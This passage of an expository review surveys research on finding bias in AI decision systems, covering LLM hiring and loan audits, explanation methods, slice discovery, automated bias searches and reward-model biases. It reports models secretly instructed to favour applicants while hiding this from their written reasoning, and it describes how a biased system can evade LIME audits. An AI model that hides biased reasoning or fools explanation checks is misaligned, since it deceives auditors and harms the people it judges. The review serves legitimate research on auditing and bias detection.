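Roy, Majumdar and Deb found something similar in *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026). They tested four open models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, on 210 resumes for jobs in India. Surnames associated with legally protected castes and tribes made no significant overall difference to scores, and a parallel test with US surnames also found little or no bias. Yet one model gave the same resume 55 points out of 100 under the name Pooja Nadar and 78 under Pooja Duraisamy. The researchers picked out such cases after seeing the results, and some went in the other direction, so they may reflect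 unstable scoring rather than caste prejudice.

The order of the resumes had a much clearer effect. All four models chose the stronger of two candidates more often when that candidate's resume came second. Two of the models chose the stronger candidate less than half the time when that candidate's resume came first. An audit of protected attributes alone would have missed this effect.

These two audits provide little evidence about the most capable commercial models. Roy and colleagues tested only open models, and most of the models Gao and colleagues chose from the leading US companies were smaller, cheaper versions.

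### Is evaluation the obstacle?

The main problem might be how researchers measure bias, since the results depend so much on the prompt. In *Position*, an ICML conference paper, Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) argue that fairness failures in generative models are ultimately an evaluation problem. The measured bias depends on the wording of the prompts, the randomness in the model's output and the software that scores the answers. It also depends on how researchers treat refusals, which they often discard as missing data even though a model may refuse some groups more than others. Two teams can therefore reach incompatible conclusions about the same model without either making a mistake. Nobody can then tell whether a new method reduced bias, moved it elsewhere or merely benefited from a favorable test. *Position* proposes a standard form, the Fairness Card, on which teams would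 report these choices.

To illustrate the problem, they had Qwen2.5-7B write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. They flagged a group if stereotyped keywords appeared in more than 5% of the texts about it. They flagged all four groups when they asked the model to continue a story, but none when they asked for a human-resources memo.

This example is weaker evidence than it seems. The flags show that the stories contained more stereotyped words, not that the model treated the groups unequally. When the researchers pooled all the prompts, the largest difference between groups on any measure was about six percentage points. Stories and memos are also different tasks, and the model may use more stereotypes in stories. If so, both audits were right about the task they tested, and the only mistake would be to apply either result to the whole model.

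Nguyen and Tan's results for Gemma 2B are a stronger example. The model favored white applicants to university when it had to infer race from names. When the profile stated the applicant's race, the model admitted 19% of white applicants, compared with 57% of Black and 71% of Latino applicants. Both tests concerned the same decision, but they gave opposite results about which group the model disadvantaged.

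Vladimirova and colleagues write that their proposal would be less urgent if large studies found stable conclusions across different prompts. The hiring studies suggest that conclusions change with the prompt, which is a strong reason to report test conditions in detail. But better tests don't reduce bias by themselves. Karvonen and Marks found that anti-bias instructions failed when they made their prompts more realistic, and they still needed a different method to close the gap. Nguyen and Tan measured their correction's failure on bulleted lists but had no remedy for it. Audits also can't cover every combination of company description, resume format and hiring rule, which is one reason Karvonen and Marks prefer to correct the model internally.

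## Do explanations help people find a bias they did not suspect?

The hiring tests found biases because researchers had thought to vary names, colleges or the order of resumes. A bias that nobody thinks to test for stays hidden. Post hoc explanations, which software produces to account for a trained model's decisions, are meant to help find such biases. An explanation might, for example, rank the features that mattered. The argument is that developers who could see what a model relies on would notice shortcuts they had never suspected and could correct them.

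In the best-known demonstration, an explanation method called LIME showed that a model relied on snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. But the researchers had deliberately trained the model on biased photographs, so they knew what a good explanation would show. The idea that explanations help people find bias has nevertheless become popular. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) cites a survey in which 26 of the 28 sets of AI principles that addressed explainability also addressed fairness.

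### Three kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its effect on a decision. For tables of data, the most common method is SHAP, which splits a prediction into a sum:

predicted risk = base value + φ₁ + φ₂ + φ₃ + …

Each φ is one feature's contribution, averaged over all possible combinations of the other features. Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, give an example from the German Credit data. A model predicted a 70% chance that an applicant was a bad credit risk. The feature that counted most against the applicant was the loan's length of 48 months, compared with an average of about 18 months for approved applicants.

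Because the contributions add up, SHAP can also divide a gap between groups among the features, as Pi mentions. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 20% for group A and 32% for group B. If short credit histories lower the prediction by an average of 2 points in group A and raise it by 5 in group B, they account for 7 of the 12 points. This is a good way to investigate a gap that somebody has already measured, but it requires a record of each person's group, and someone has to do the analysis. Amsterdam's welfare model showed every feature's contribution, but the city never traced the model's bias to particular features.

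Concept activation measures how much a model's answers depend on an idea the user supplies. Suppose a model estimates children's bone age from hand X-rays, and a developer wonders whether the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image. The developer collects images with the tag and finds the direction in the model's activations that separates them from other images, much as Karvonen and Marks found a direction for race. The method then calculates whether moving along that direction raises the score for a particular age group.

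Training-example ranking orders the training images by how much they affected the model's answer for one X-ray. It estimates how much the model's error on that X-ray would change if a given training image had slightly more weight in training. If the X-ray has a tag and the top-ranked training images all have one too, the model may be relying on the tag.

### A hospital tag, a stripe and a blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested all three kinds of explanation on models whose shortcuts they had planted. They added a hospital tag, a vertical stripe or a blurred background to the training images of one class only, such as hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a model as defective if adding the signal to images from other classes made it assign more than 85% of them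 to the class that had the signal in training. For a normal model, that figure had to stay below 10% for every signal. They repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

For feature attribution, they compared heat maps, which show how strongly each part of an image affected the answer. The four methods used to make the maps all start from how sensitive the answer is to each pixel, and differ in how they clean up the result. The similarity score runs up to 1, and they regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table shows the results for the tag on hand X-rays.

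| | Input gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal: defective model's map compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Unknown signal: defective and normal models' maps of untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| False alarm: defective and normal models' maps of tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
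| False alarm: normal model's map compared with a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The first row shows that a developer who suspects the tag can look at a tagged image and see that the map highlights it. This didn't work for the blur, where the known-signal score was between 0.13 and 0.35 for every method and every type of image.

The last row is more worrying, because the maps also partly highlighted the tag when the model didn't rely on it. On the dog photographs, the input gradient matched the tag slightly better in normal models (0.76) than in defective ones (0.71). A developer who saw such a map could easily waste time investigating a shortcut that the model didn't use.

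The second row represents a developer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at images without one. High similarity would mean that the defective model's maps look like a normal model's. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal the problem, but three of the four scores are low by their own scale, so the maps did differ. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing how much the maps of two normal models would differ. A developer also usually has no normal model to compare with the defective one.

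Concept activation detected the tag and the stripe when the researchers tested for them, but it was less reliable for the blur. It raised no false alarms. A developer who tested only sensible concepts, in this case the parts of the hand that radiologists examine, would have seen no significant difference in scores between defective and normal models. The researchers also tried software that proposes concepts by cutting images into segments, but it isolated the tag in only a quarter of the examples.

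Training-example ranking worked when the researchers started from an image that contained the signal. A common check on such rankings is the share of top-ranked images that belong to the correct class. But this share was higher for the defective models, so a developer who relied on it would have trusted them more.

### The blinded study

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one group about the possible shortcuts and left the other group to find them. The table gives the median ratings.

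| | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Defective model, not told | Defective model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training-example ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who knew about the shortcuts and saw concept activation explanations rejected the defective model. Those who knew about the shortcuts but saw no explanation rated it 4, higher than the normal model, so a warning was little use without a way to check whether the model relied on the shortcuts.

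The results for people who weren't told about the bias are slightly better than the paper's title suggests. All three kinds of explanation lowered the defective model's rating from 4 to 3, and the paper reports these results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and concept activation, the normal model's rating stayed at 4, so these two seem to have made people doubt the right model. But 3 is only the middle of the scale, and a developer with vague doubts still wouldn't know what to fix.

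### Information that people can't see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that some explanations do contain evidence of unknown shortcuts. They objected that the similarity scores have no clear meaning and can't be compared across kinds of explanation. In a test with simple shapes, heat maps of pure noise scored a nearly perfect 0.965 on the known-signal measure.

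They replaced the human with a classifier. For each of three planted signals (a small square, a stripe and random noise), they trained 100 defective models that relied on the signal and 100 models that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 140 of these models, then classified the remaining 60 as defective or not. Guessing would be right half the time, and the classifier scored about 51% on explanations made of noise.

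On real explanations of models that classified simple shapes, the classifier was right for 72% to 83% of heat maps, about 80% to 89% of training-example rankings, and 71% to 74% of concept explanations. The most relevant images are those from the affected class that lacked the signal, since a developer who didn't know about the signal might have only these. For these images, the classifier was right for 84% to 90% of heat maps.

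This shows that the explanations of defective models differ consistently from those of normal ones. But a person may not be able to use the difference, which Cardozo and colleagues say is often imperceptible. Their classifier was also trained on dozens of models that the researchers had already sorted into defective and normal for that particular signal, so a developer would have to know about the shortcut before building such a classifier. The classifier also outputs only yes or no, so even a correct alarm wouldn't identify the feature to correct.

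### Studies in which explanations helped

The strongest evidence that explanations help comes from a new version of the wolf and husky experiment. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) showed people photographs with the model's answers, then asked them to predict its answers for new photographs. Half of the answers were wrong, so knowing what a wolf looks like didn't help people predict them. Some people also saw heat maps with the first photographs, but not with the new ones.

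After three short sessions, people who had seen no heat maps predicted the model's answer correctly 62.9% of the time. Those who had seen heat maps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights broad regions of an image, were correct 84.1% of the time. People who saw heat maps unrelated to the model scored 61.4%, so the improvement wasn't just due to paying more attention.

Heat maps helped less with two kinds of leaf, and not at all with two species of fox that a standard ImageNet model often confused. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows where the important part of an image is but not what matters about it. A viewer can guess the rule if the map highlights snow, but if it highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model responds to the ear's shape, size or color.

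This also helps reconcile the experiment with the blinded study. Snow or grass is easy to name and fills its own region in the photographs people inspect. A blur has no clear location in an image, and a heat map can't reveal a tag if the developer never opens a tagged image.

Grad-CAM was less useful for judging how biased a model was. In *Investigating Bias in Image Classification using Model Explanations*, Tong and Kagal (2020) trained five models to tell doctors from nurses. One model was trained on photographs in which all the doctors were men and all the nurses were women. Another was trained on equal numbers of men and women in each job, and the training sets for the other three fell in between or had the opposite bias. They inspected 200 Grad-CAM heat maps per model and counted those that highlighted the face, head or hair rather than, for example, a stethoscope.

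| Training photographs | Gap in accuracy between subgroups (percentage points) | Heat maps suggesting gender bias |
|---|---|---|
| Only male doctors and female nurses | 19.4 | 38 of 200 |
| Balanced | 2.0 | 32 of 200 |
| Only female doctors and male nurses | 25.9 | 38 of 200 |

The gap was about ten times as large in the biased models, but the heat maps looked almost the same. Anyone who inspected only the balanced model would have found 32 apparent signs of bias. The researchers devised another measure that tracked the true gap more closely, but it compared errors between subgroups, so it needed the group labels that explanations were supposed to make unnecessary.

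### Explanations or plain examples?

Even when explanations help, a simpler method might help as much. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) invented two block-shaped animals that differ in the position of their legs. They trained a model on images in which the animals' color and the shape of their blocks were also correlated with the species. Participants had to say which of five attributes affected the model's answers. One group saw only a grid of images sorted by the model's answer and confidence. Another saw counterfactual images, in which software gradually alters an animal until the model's answer changes. A third saw concepts that software had found.

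| | Overall | Color (relevant) | Background (irrelevant) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grid | 80.8% | 59.2% | 95.8% |
| Counterfactual images | 84.5% | 82.3% | 79.0% |
| Concepts | 32.2% | 32.2% | 18.6% |

The overall difference between the grid and the counterfactual images was not statistically significant. Counterfactuals made the color bias, the hardest to spot in the grid, much easier to find. But they also slightly changed the background, and some people took this as a sign that the background mattered. People who were shown the concepts did worse than they would have by guessing.

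Many participants assumed that if color mattered, it would separate the two species completely. When they saw a blue animal of each species, they decided that color was irrelevant, and most people who reasoned this way missed the bias. Real biases are also usually matters of degree, so people could make the same mistake with a loan model that approves many women, but fewer than it should.

The task was also easier than finding an unsuspected bias, because the experiment gave people a list of five attributes to consider. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) had the same limitation. It showed 818 people explanations of decisions by loan models. In its main comparison of explanation tools, the model was more likely to approve men. People who understood the model better perceived more bias in it and trusted it less, which is what a good explanation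 should achieve. But every display listed the applicant's sex among five features, and the survey asked whether the model included discriminating factors.

Sixt and colleagues think people often find real biases just by looking at a model's decisions. They mention Twitter's image-cropping software, which favored white people over people of color. Twitter users discovered this without any explanation tool.

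### Explanations that reassure

More information can also make people less likely to notice a bias. Correll, Havens and Nourani (*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, July 2026) built a model that predicts whether law graduates will pass the bar exam. It predicts that every Black man will fail and everyone else will pass. Most candidates in the data passed, so predicting a pass for everyone would be right 94.8% of the time. The model is right 93.7% of the time, which sounds impressive without that comparison.

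They showed 83 people eight candidates and the model's prediction for each, and asked whether each candidate would pass. Three groups saw different amounts of information, all of it true. The first saw little more than the candidates' profiles and the predictions. The second also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. The third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's grades and other features, and short profiles of similar candidates.

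People with the fullest display agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. When the model was wrong, they followed it 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3%. They also trusted it more than the group with the least information did. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, more than in either of the others, but nobody in any group worked out the rule.

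The experiment tested a display designed to distract, so it doesn't show that good explanations mislead people. Correll and colleagues deliberately left out feature importance, which would have exposed the model at once because it used only race and gender. They also showed whether similar candidates had actually passed instead of what the model had predicted for them, which hid that the model failed every Black man. But a company could produce a similar display unintentionally by including many charts and leaving out the one that would reveal the bias.

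Ordinary explanations may have a milder version of this effect. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with more than 1,500 people, in which explanations made participants more likely to accept a model's recommendations, even wrong ones.

### How to hide a bias from an explanation

A lender accused of discrimination may have reason to falsify its explanations. Pi describes research in which modifying a biased model caused the explanation methods LIME and SHAP to produce innocent-looking explanations.

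A dishonest developer can hide bias from explanation methods such as LIME by exploiting how they collect evidence. LIME makes many altered copies of an applicant's record, runs the model on each and fits a simple formula to the results. Some copies describe people who could not exist, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years in the same job, so the developer can add a component that detects artificial records. The system then decides by race when a record looks real and by income when it looks artificial. Because LIME's formula mostly reflects the artificial records, it shows income as the main factor.

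Heat maps have a similar weakness. Pi cites work in which researchers made changes to the input that were too small to see and altered the explanation however they chose, while the network's answer stayed almost the same.

The trick with artificial records doesn't change how the system treats real applicants. So an auditor who has the real decisions and knows each applicant's group can still find the gap, but only for the groups the auditor thinks to compare.

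A biased model can also look harmless when nobody has tried to hide its bias. If it relies on many weak proxies, none of them may stand out in a ranking of important features.

### Explanations written by language models

Few loan applicants can interpret a SHAP score of +0.135, so developers increasingly have language models turn the scores into plain prose. In November 2026, Van den Bulck and colleagues tested whether this step treats groups equally. They had five language models explain each of 400 unfavorable decisions about credit, promotion, schooling and law school admission. The models that made the decisions did not use protected attributes. The researchers gave the language models the person's true attributes, withheld them, or changed one.

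Stating an applicant's race in the prompt changed some of the explanations. Among Claude Sonnet 4.6's explanations to law school applicants, 38% of those for non-white applicants and 12% of those for white applicants included an assurance that characteristics such as race had played no part in the decision. When the researchers relabeled the non-white applicants as white, the share fell from 38% to 10%. Explanations were limited to 250 words, so these assurances left less room for other content. Explanations for non-white applicants covered 14.7% of the less important features when the prompt gave their race and 28.0% when it did not.

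Withholding the attributes removed most of these differences, but a language model still replaced a surprising fact with a plausible falsehood. In the data on Saudi employees, having one to five years of experience always counted in the person's favor. GPT-4o mini presented it as a disadvantage in 37 of 39 cases, apparently on the assumption that more experience is better. More women than men had one to five years of experience, so women received more false explanations. For 37% of women and 70% of men, GPT-4o mini correctly stated whether the most important feature helped or hurt the person.

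Better language models made far fewer of these errors. The two smallest models described more than half of the favorable features as unfavorable, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The study covers only the wording of explanations, not whether the underlying decisions were biased. But the errors matter to anyone looking for an unsuspected bias, because a feature that counts in an unexpected direction may be the first sign of one. A developer who reads only a weaker language model's prose could miss that sign, even when the SHAP scores show the direction correctly.

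## Can automated searches find unsuspected biases?

An explanation helps only if someone looks at the right case and notices something odd. Several research groups have tried to automate that step. Their software searches a model's decisions, or the data behind them, and reports what may be biasing the model.

### Grouping a model's errors

Slice discovery looks for groups of cases, called slices, that share a recognizable feature and on which a model makes many errors. For example, a model that detects collapsed lungs on X-rays may rely on the chest drains that doctors insert as treatment, and so miss collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. If nobody has recorded which X-rays show drains, a developer can't compare the model's performance on X-rays with and without them, but a search through the errors might still find the slice.

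Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, describe a tool that works in three steps. First, a network trained on images with captions turns each image into a list of numbers. Images with similar content get similar lists, and so do phrases that describe that content. Second, the tool sorts the images into groups. An image fits a group well if this product is large:

(group's share of all images) × (probability of the image's numbers in the group) × [(probability of its correct label) × (probability of the model's answer)]^γ.

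The developer chooses γ. Low values group images that look alike, and high values group images on which the model makes the same kind of error. Third, the tool averages the numbers in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to the remainder. If a bird detector reports birds in photographs of empty sky, that phrase should be something like "sky".

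Eyuboglu and colleagues ran 1,235 tests on photographs, X-rays and recordings of brain activity, each with a known weak slice. Domino found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. But when the weakness came from a spurious correlation in the photographs, Domino's grouping step did worse than a crude method that sorts cases only by their correct label and the model's prediction. This makes sense because a model that treats drains as the sign of a collapsed lung will mostly miss the condition in patients without drains, so the missed cases already form the slice.

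### Reading the groups

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from slices. The model recognized everyday objects, and its errors were natural rather than planted. Fifteen computer science students judged 40 slices, half from Domino and half from a similar tool called PlaneSpot, along with 20 random selections of errors. For each slice, three students looked at 20 photographs and described the kind of photograph they thought the model did badly on. The researchers then gathered new photographs that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for that type of object.

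The students' descriptions were correct for 73% of Domino's slices, 49% of PlaneSpot's and 35% of the random selections. These figures cover the 136 of 180 descriptions for which the researchers found enough photographs. Only the difference between Domino and the random selections was statistically significant. All three students gave the same description, such as "broccoli on pizza", for only a quarter of the 40 slices.

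Descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the photographs in a slice had a lot in common. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the description, it was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all the slices from the two tools. Johnson and colleagues think this happens because the tools look for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains, whether or not there is snow. Among 100 photographs of trains in snow it will miss about 30, and a tool may put 20 of those into one slice. Someone who sees only those 20 errors will wrongly blame the snow, and only a test on new photographs would reveal the mistake.

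Slice discovery also needs correct labels, since it defines an error as a disagreement with the label. It would therefore have missed the bias in the health-care software that predicted costs instead of illness.

### Searching for details that change decisions

When a language model screens resumes or loan applications, there is often no correct answer to compare its decision with. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, therefore search for details that change the decision. Karvonen and Marks found unverbalized biases in hiring by testing race and gender, and this search looks for the same kind of bias but selects the factors to test automatically.

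1. Software sorts the cases into 10 clusters and picks three from each. A language model, OpenAI's o3, reads these 30 cases and proposes factors that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. For each factor, a second language model rewrites cases in two versions, one with the factor and one without it or with its opposite. A third model rejects factors whose rewrites change too much else.
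3. The tested model decides the original cases and writes out its reasoning. If it cites a factor as a reason in more than 30% of its answers, the search drops that factor.
4. The tested model decides both versions of about 200 cases, and the number doubles at each later stage. The search counts how many decisions change in each direction. It drops a factor if the model cites it in more than 30% of the changed cases.
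5. A statistical test checks whether significantly more decisions change in one direction than in the other. The search stops early for factors with very strong evidence or almost no chance of reaching significance, which saves about a third of the computation.

The researchers also correct for the number of tests. For loans, 152 factors passed the quality check. If none of them mattered, testing each one at the usual 5% cutoff would still flag about eight by chance. Dividing the cutoff by 152 lowers it to about 0.03% per factor and keeps the chance of even one false alarm below 5%.

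### Strong evidence of a small effect

In one result, Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their application mentioned a minority religion rather than a majority one. The test covered 2,500 applications. Suppose that 224 applicants got the loan only in the minority version and 131 only in the majority version. (These two counts are invented, but they match the reported gap and roughly match the reported significance.) The gap is (224 − 131) / 2,500, or 3.7 points. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired decisions like these, uses only the cases that changed:

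(224 − 131)² / (224 + 131) = 8,649 / 355 ≈ 24.4.

If religion made no difference, each change would be equally likely to go either way. On average, about 178 of the 355 changes would go each way, with a standard deviation of about 9, so 224 is almost five standard deviations above the average. The probability of a result at least this lopsided is below one in a million. A statistic of about 13 would have been enough to pass the corrected cutoff.

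The effect is still small. The decision stayed the same for 2,145 applicants, or 86%, and the net change was 93 approvals. The evidence is strong because there are many cases, not because the bias is large. A single changed decision proves little, because the model's answers vary somewhat from run to run and some of the 355 decisions that changed would have changed anyway.

Arcuschin and colleagues somewhat understate how precise their results are. They report that a third of their 95% confidence intervals include zero, which is odd for effects that passed such a strict test. This is probably because their formula treats the two versions as separate groups of applicants. A paired calculation with the counts above gives an interval of about 2.2 to 5.2 points, compared with their 0.4 to 7.0.

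### Results for seven models

The researchers tested seven models released in 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, QwQ-32B, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two sizes of Gemma 3. The search returned 52 biases with an average size of 3.4 points, although many came from testing the same thing in different ways. For example, some rewrites signaled gender with pronouns and others with first names. The table shows the size of each bias in percentage points and how many of the seven models had it.

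| Favored applicants | Hiring | Loans | University admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 5 models, 2.8–5.1 | 5 models, 1.5–2.8 | 3 models, 2.6–6.0 |
| Racial or ethnic minorities | 5 models, 2.7–5.1 | 2 models, 2.0–6.0 | 4 models, 2.6–5.8 |
| Religious minorities | – | 1 model, 3.7 | – |
| Spanish speakers | 1 model, 4.0 | – | – |
| People who write flawless English | – | 3 models, 2.1–4.8 | – |
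| People who write formally | – | 2 models, 3.3–4.4 | – |

The hiring results match what Karvonen and Marks found by hand with the same resumes, which suggests that the search works. But they are weaker evidence that it can find unsuspected biases, because the instructions told o3 to pay special attention to protected attributes. The language and style biases are better evidence of this, though they were less widespread. The researchers found no significant effect of Spanish fluency on loans or admissions, or of formal writing on hiring.

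They also planted biases by secretly instructing one of the Gemma models to favor or reject certain applicants and to hide this in its reasoning. The search detected 34 of the 40 planted biases and always got the direction right. It missed the other six because it mistook related words in the model's reasoning for an admission of the bias. But the planted factors all came from the list the search had already proposed, so this experiment tested every step except proposing possible biases.

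### Biases the search can miss

The search tests only the factors that o3 proposes. When the researchers repeated the loan search five times on one model, it found gender bias every time, the two writing biases four times and ethnic bias only twice. The search also rewrites one application at a time, so it could not have found the effect of resume order that Roy and colleagues measured. With 1,000 to 2,000 cases, it reliably detects only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more.

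Discarding the factors that a model cites in its answers can remove those with the largest effects. In one hiring test, better English raised the acceptance rate by 21.5 points, far more than any hidden bias, but the model cited it in 79% of its answers. Grok 4.1 Fast had no reported biases in admissions, mainly because it cited 69 of the 79 factors in its ordinary answers. A factor counts as cited even when the model dismisses it, so a model could write that an applicant's ethnicity is irrelevant, favor the applicant because of it, and have no bias reported. This filter suits researchers who want to know whether written reasoning can be trusted, but a developer who wants to reduce bias should also look at the discarded factors.

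### What else did the rewrite change?

Rewriting a case to change one factor often changes others. In one published example, Gemma 3 27B rejected a casually worded request for a vacation loan and approved a formal one. But the formal version also described the vacation as "much-needed" and mentioned the applicant's family, so the formal wording may not be why the model approved it.

Spanish fluency has a similar problem, because the resume rewritten to include it also gained experience in translating documents. To test whether the models favored language skills or were responding to ethnicity, the researchers gave four models resumes with different languages added. Spanish raised acceptance by 3.5 to 5.0 points, French by at most 2.0 and German by at most 1.0. Mandarin raised it by 5.5 points in one model and by 2.5 or less in the others. The researchers think ethnicity probably plays a part.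 The evidence is weak, because none of these effects was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the only one with the original bias.

Another experiment suggests that the rewriting itself may have an effect. The researchers chose nine factors and had the rewriting model produce new versions three times. The direction of each effect stayed the same, and the size usually varied by less than a point. But the five factors that had not counted as biases, such as skill in operating equipment, raised acceptance by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 1.6 for the four that had. Perhaps the model judging the resumes prefers one with something added. That preference can't explain the gender results, because women came out ahead whether the search tested "favors women" or "favors men".

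Even a search that clearly identifies a bias doesn't show that the bias is unfair. Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" for any systematic shift in decisions and leave whoever runs the search to judge whether it is unfair. An employer may reasonably value Spanish even if the job description doesn't ask for it. Mistakes in English probably reveal more about where applicants grew up than about whether they will repay a loan, but a lender would have to check this before deciding whether the model may use those mistakes.

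### Searching preference data

Some searches start with the training data. Much alignment training for language models uses preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. The language model can therefore learn quirks in people's choices.

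Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, searched seven preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They turned both answers in each pair into lists of numbers and subtracted one list from the other. A sparse autoencoder then broke the differences into 32 features, about four of which were active in any one pair. A language model described each feature in words, for example "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated how much each feature affected people's choices with

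probability of choosing the first answer = σ(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length),

where σ converts any number into a probability. A large positive β means that people tend to choose answers with that feature, even after allowing for a general preference for longer answers.

On LMArena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, the strongest preference was against refusals. Refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In the clearest cases, one chatbot had properly refused a toxic request, and people voted for the other chatbot's answer, which often contained unsafe content.

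Movva and colleagues reversed the votes in the 1,000 pairs where this feature was strongest and trained a small reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would score 25%), and its performance on other tasks did not change significantly. This is good evidence that searching the data can lead to an effective repair. Earlier research had already found that training on LMArena data made models less safe, but the search identified which votes to correct. The researchers still had to decide that the voters were wrong.

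Other features needed more interpretation. In one dataset, emphasizing environmental sustainability lowered an answer's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although three quarters of the people choosing described themselves as politically left or center. They probably rejected these answers because sustainability had nothing to do with their questions. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to penalize the topic even where it is relevant. The autoencoder found the correlation, but someone had to read the examples to see that it was spurious.

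*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis et al., 2025) uses a language model to summarize preference data as a list of written principles, which may reveal annotators' biases. Movva and colleagues compared this method with their own. Theirs found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences, including the votes against refusals, which the written principles missed.

### Searching reward models

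Preference data don't show everything about the reward model trained on them, so other researchers search the reward model itself. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, had a language model repeatedly propose and refine possible biases. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often wrongly favored answers with made-up content or with redundant spacing, which few people would have thought to test for.

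In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) went on to remove the biases they found. They trained a language model to explain why one answer scored higher than another. To check an explanation, they added the supposed cause to the lower-scoring answer and removed it from the higher-scoring one. The explanation passed if the lower-scoring answer's score rose and the higher-scoring answer's score fell. Even after training, fewer than half of the explanations passed both tests, so the checking is essential.

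They used 50 pairs of answers to identify six biases in one reward model, including padding, overly polished language and repeating the user's details. They then made new training pairs by adding these features to the worse answer, which trained the reward model not to score answers higher for having them. For comparison, they trained the same reward models on an equal amount of ordinary preference data. The table shows percentage accuracy on two tests of bias.

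| Reward model and test | Before | Ordinary extra data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 74.8 | 77.8 |
| FsfairX, JudgeBiasBench | 62.6 | 65.1 | 70.4 |
| RM-Mistral, RewardHackBench | 70.2 | 76.2 | 78.7 |
| RM-Mistral, JudgeBiasBench | 69.0 | 70.1 | 74.5 |
| Skywork, RewardHackBench | 76.9 | 77.6 | 78.0 |
| Skywork, JudgeBiasBench | 75.8 | 76.4 | 76.6 |

On RewardHackBench, ordinary data alone produced 60% to 70% of the improvement. On JudgeBiasBench, the discovered biases accounted for most of the improvement in the first two models. Skywork, which started out best, hardly improved on either test. Knowing the biases therefore helped, but less than a before-and-after comparison would suggest. Not all six biases were unsuspected. Researchers already knew that reward models favor long and confident answers, and He and colleagues had included examples of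 known biases in the explainer's training data.

*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for models that link images with text. It uses a language model to describe scenes that might be misleading for each class, then adjusts the image-text model's internal representation to ignore them. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on the photographs of birds and celebrities. The method doesn't examine the training data, so the language model has to guess the shortcut. That is fairly easy for land and water birds, but a language model would be unlikely to guess that cartons in ImageNet come with a Chinese watermark.

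Finding a bias also doesn't guarantee that anyone can remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models. Preferences for long, flattering and overconfident answers persisted despite years of work on them. A simple change to the reward models' internal calculations reduced some biases but not others.
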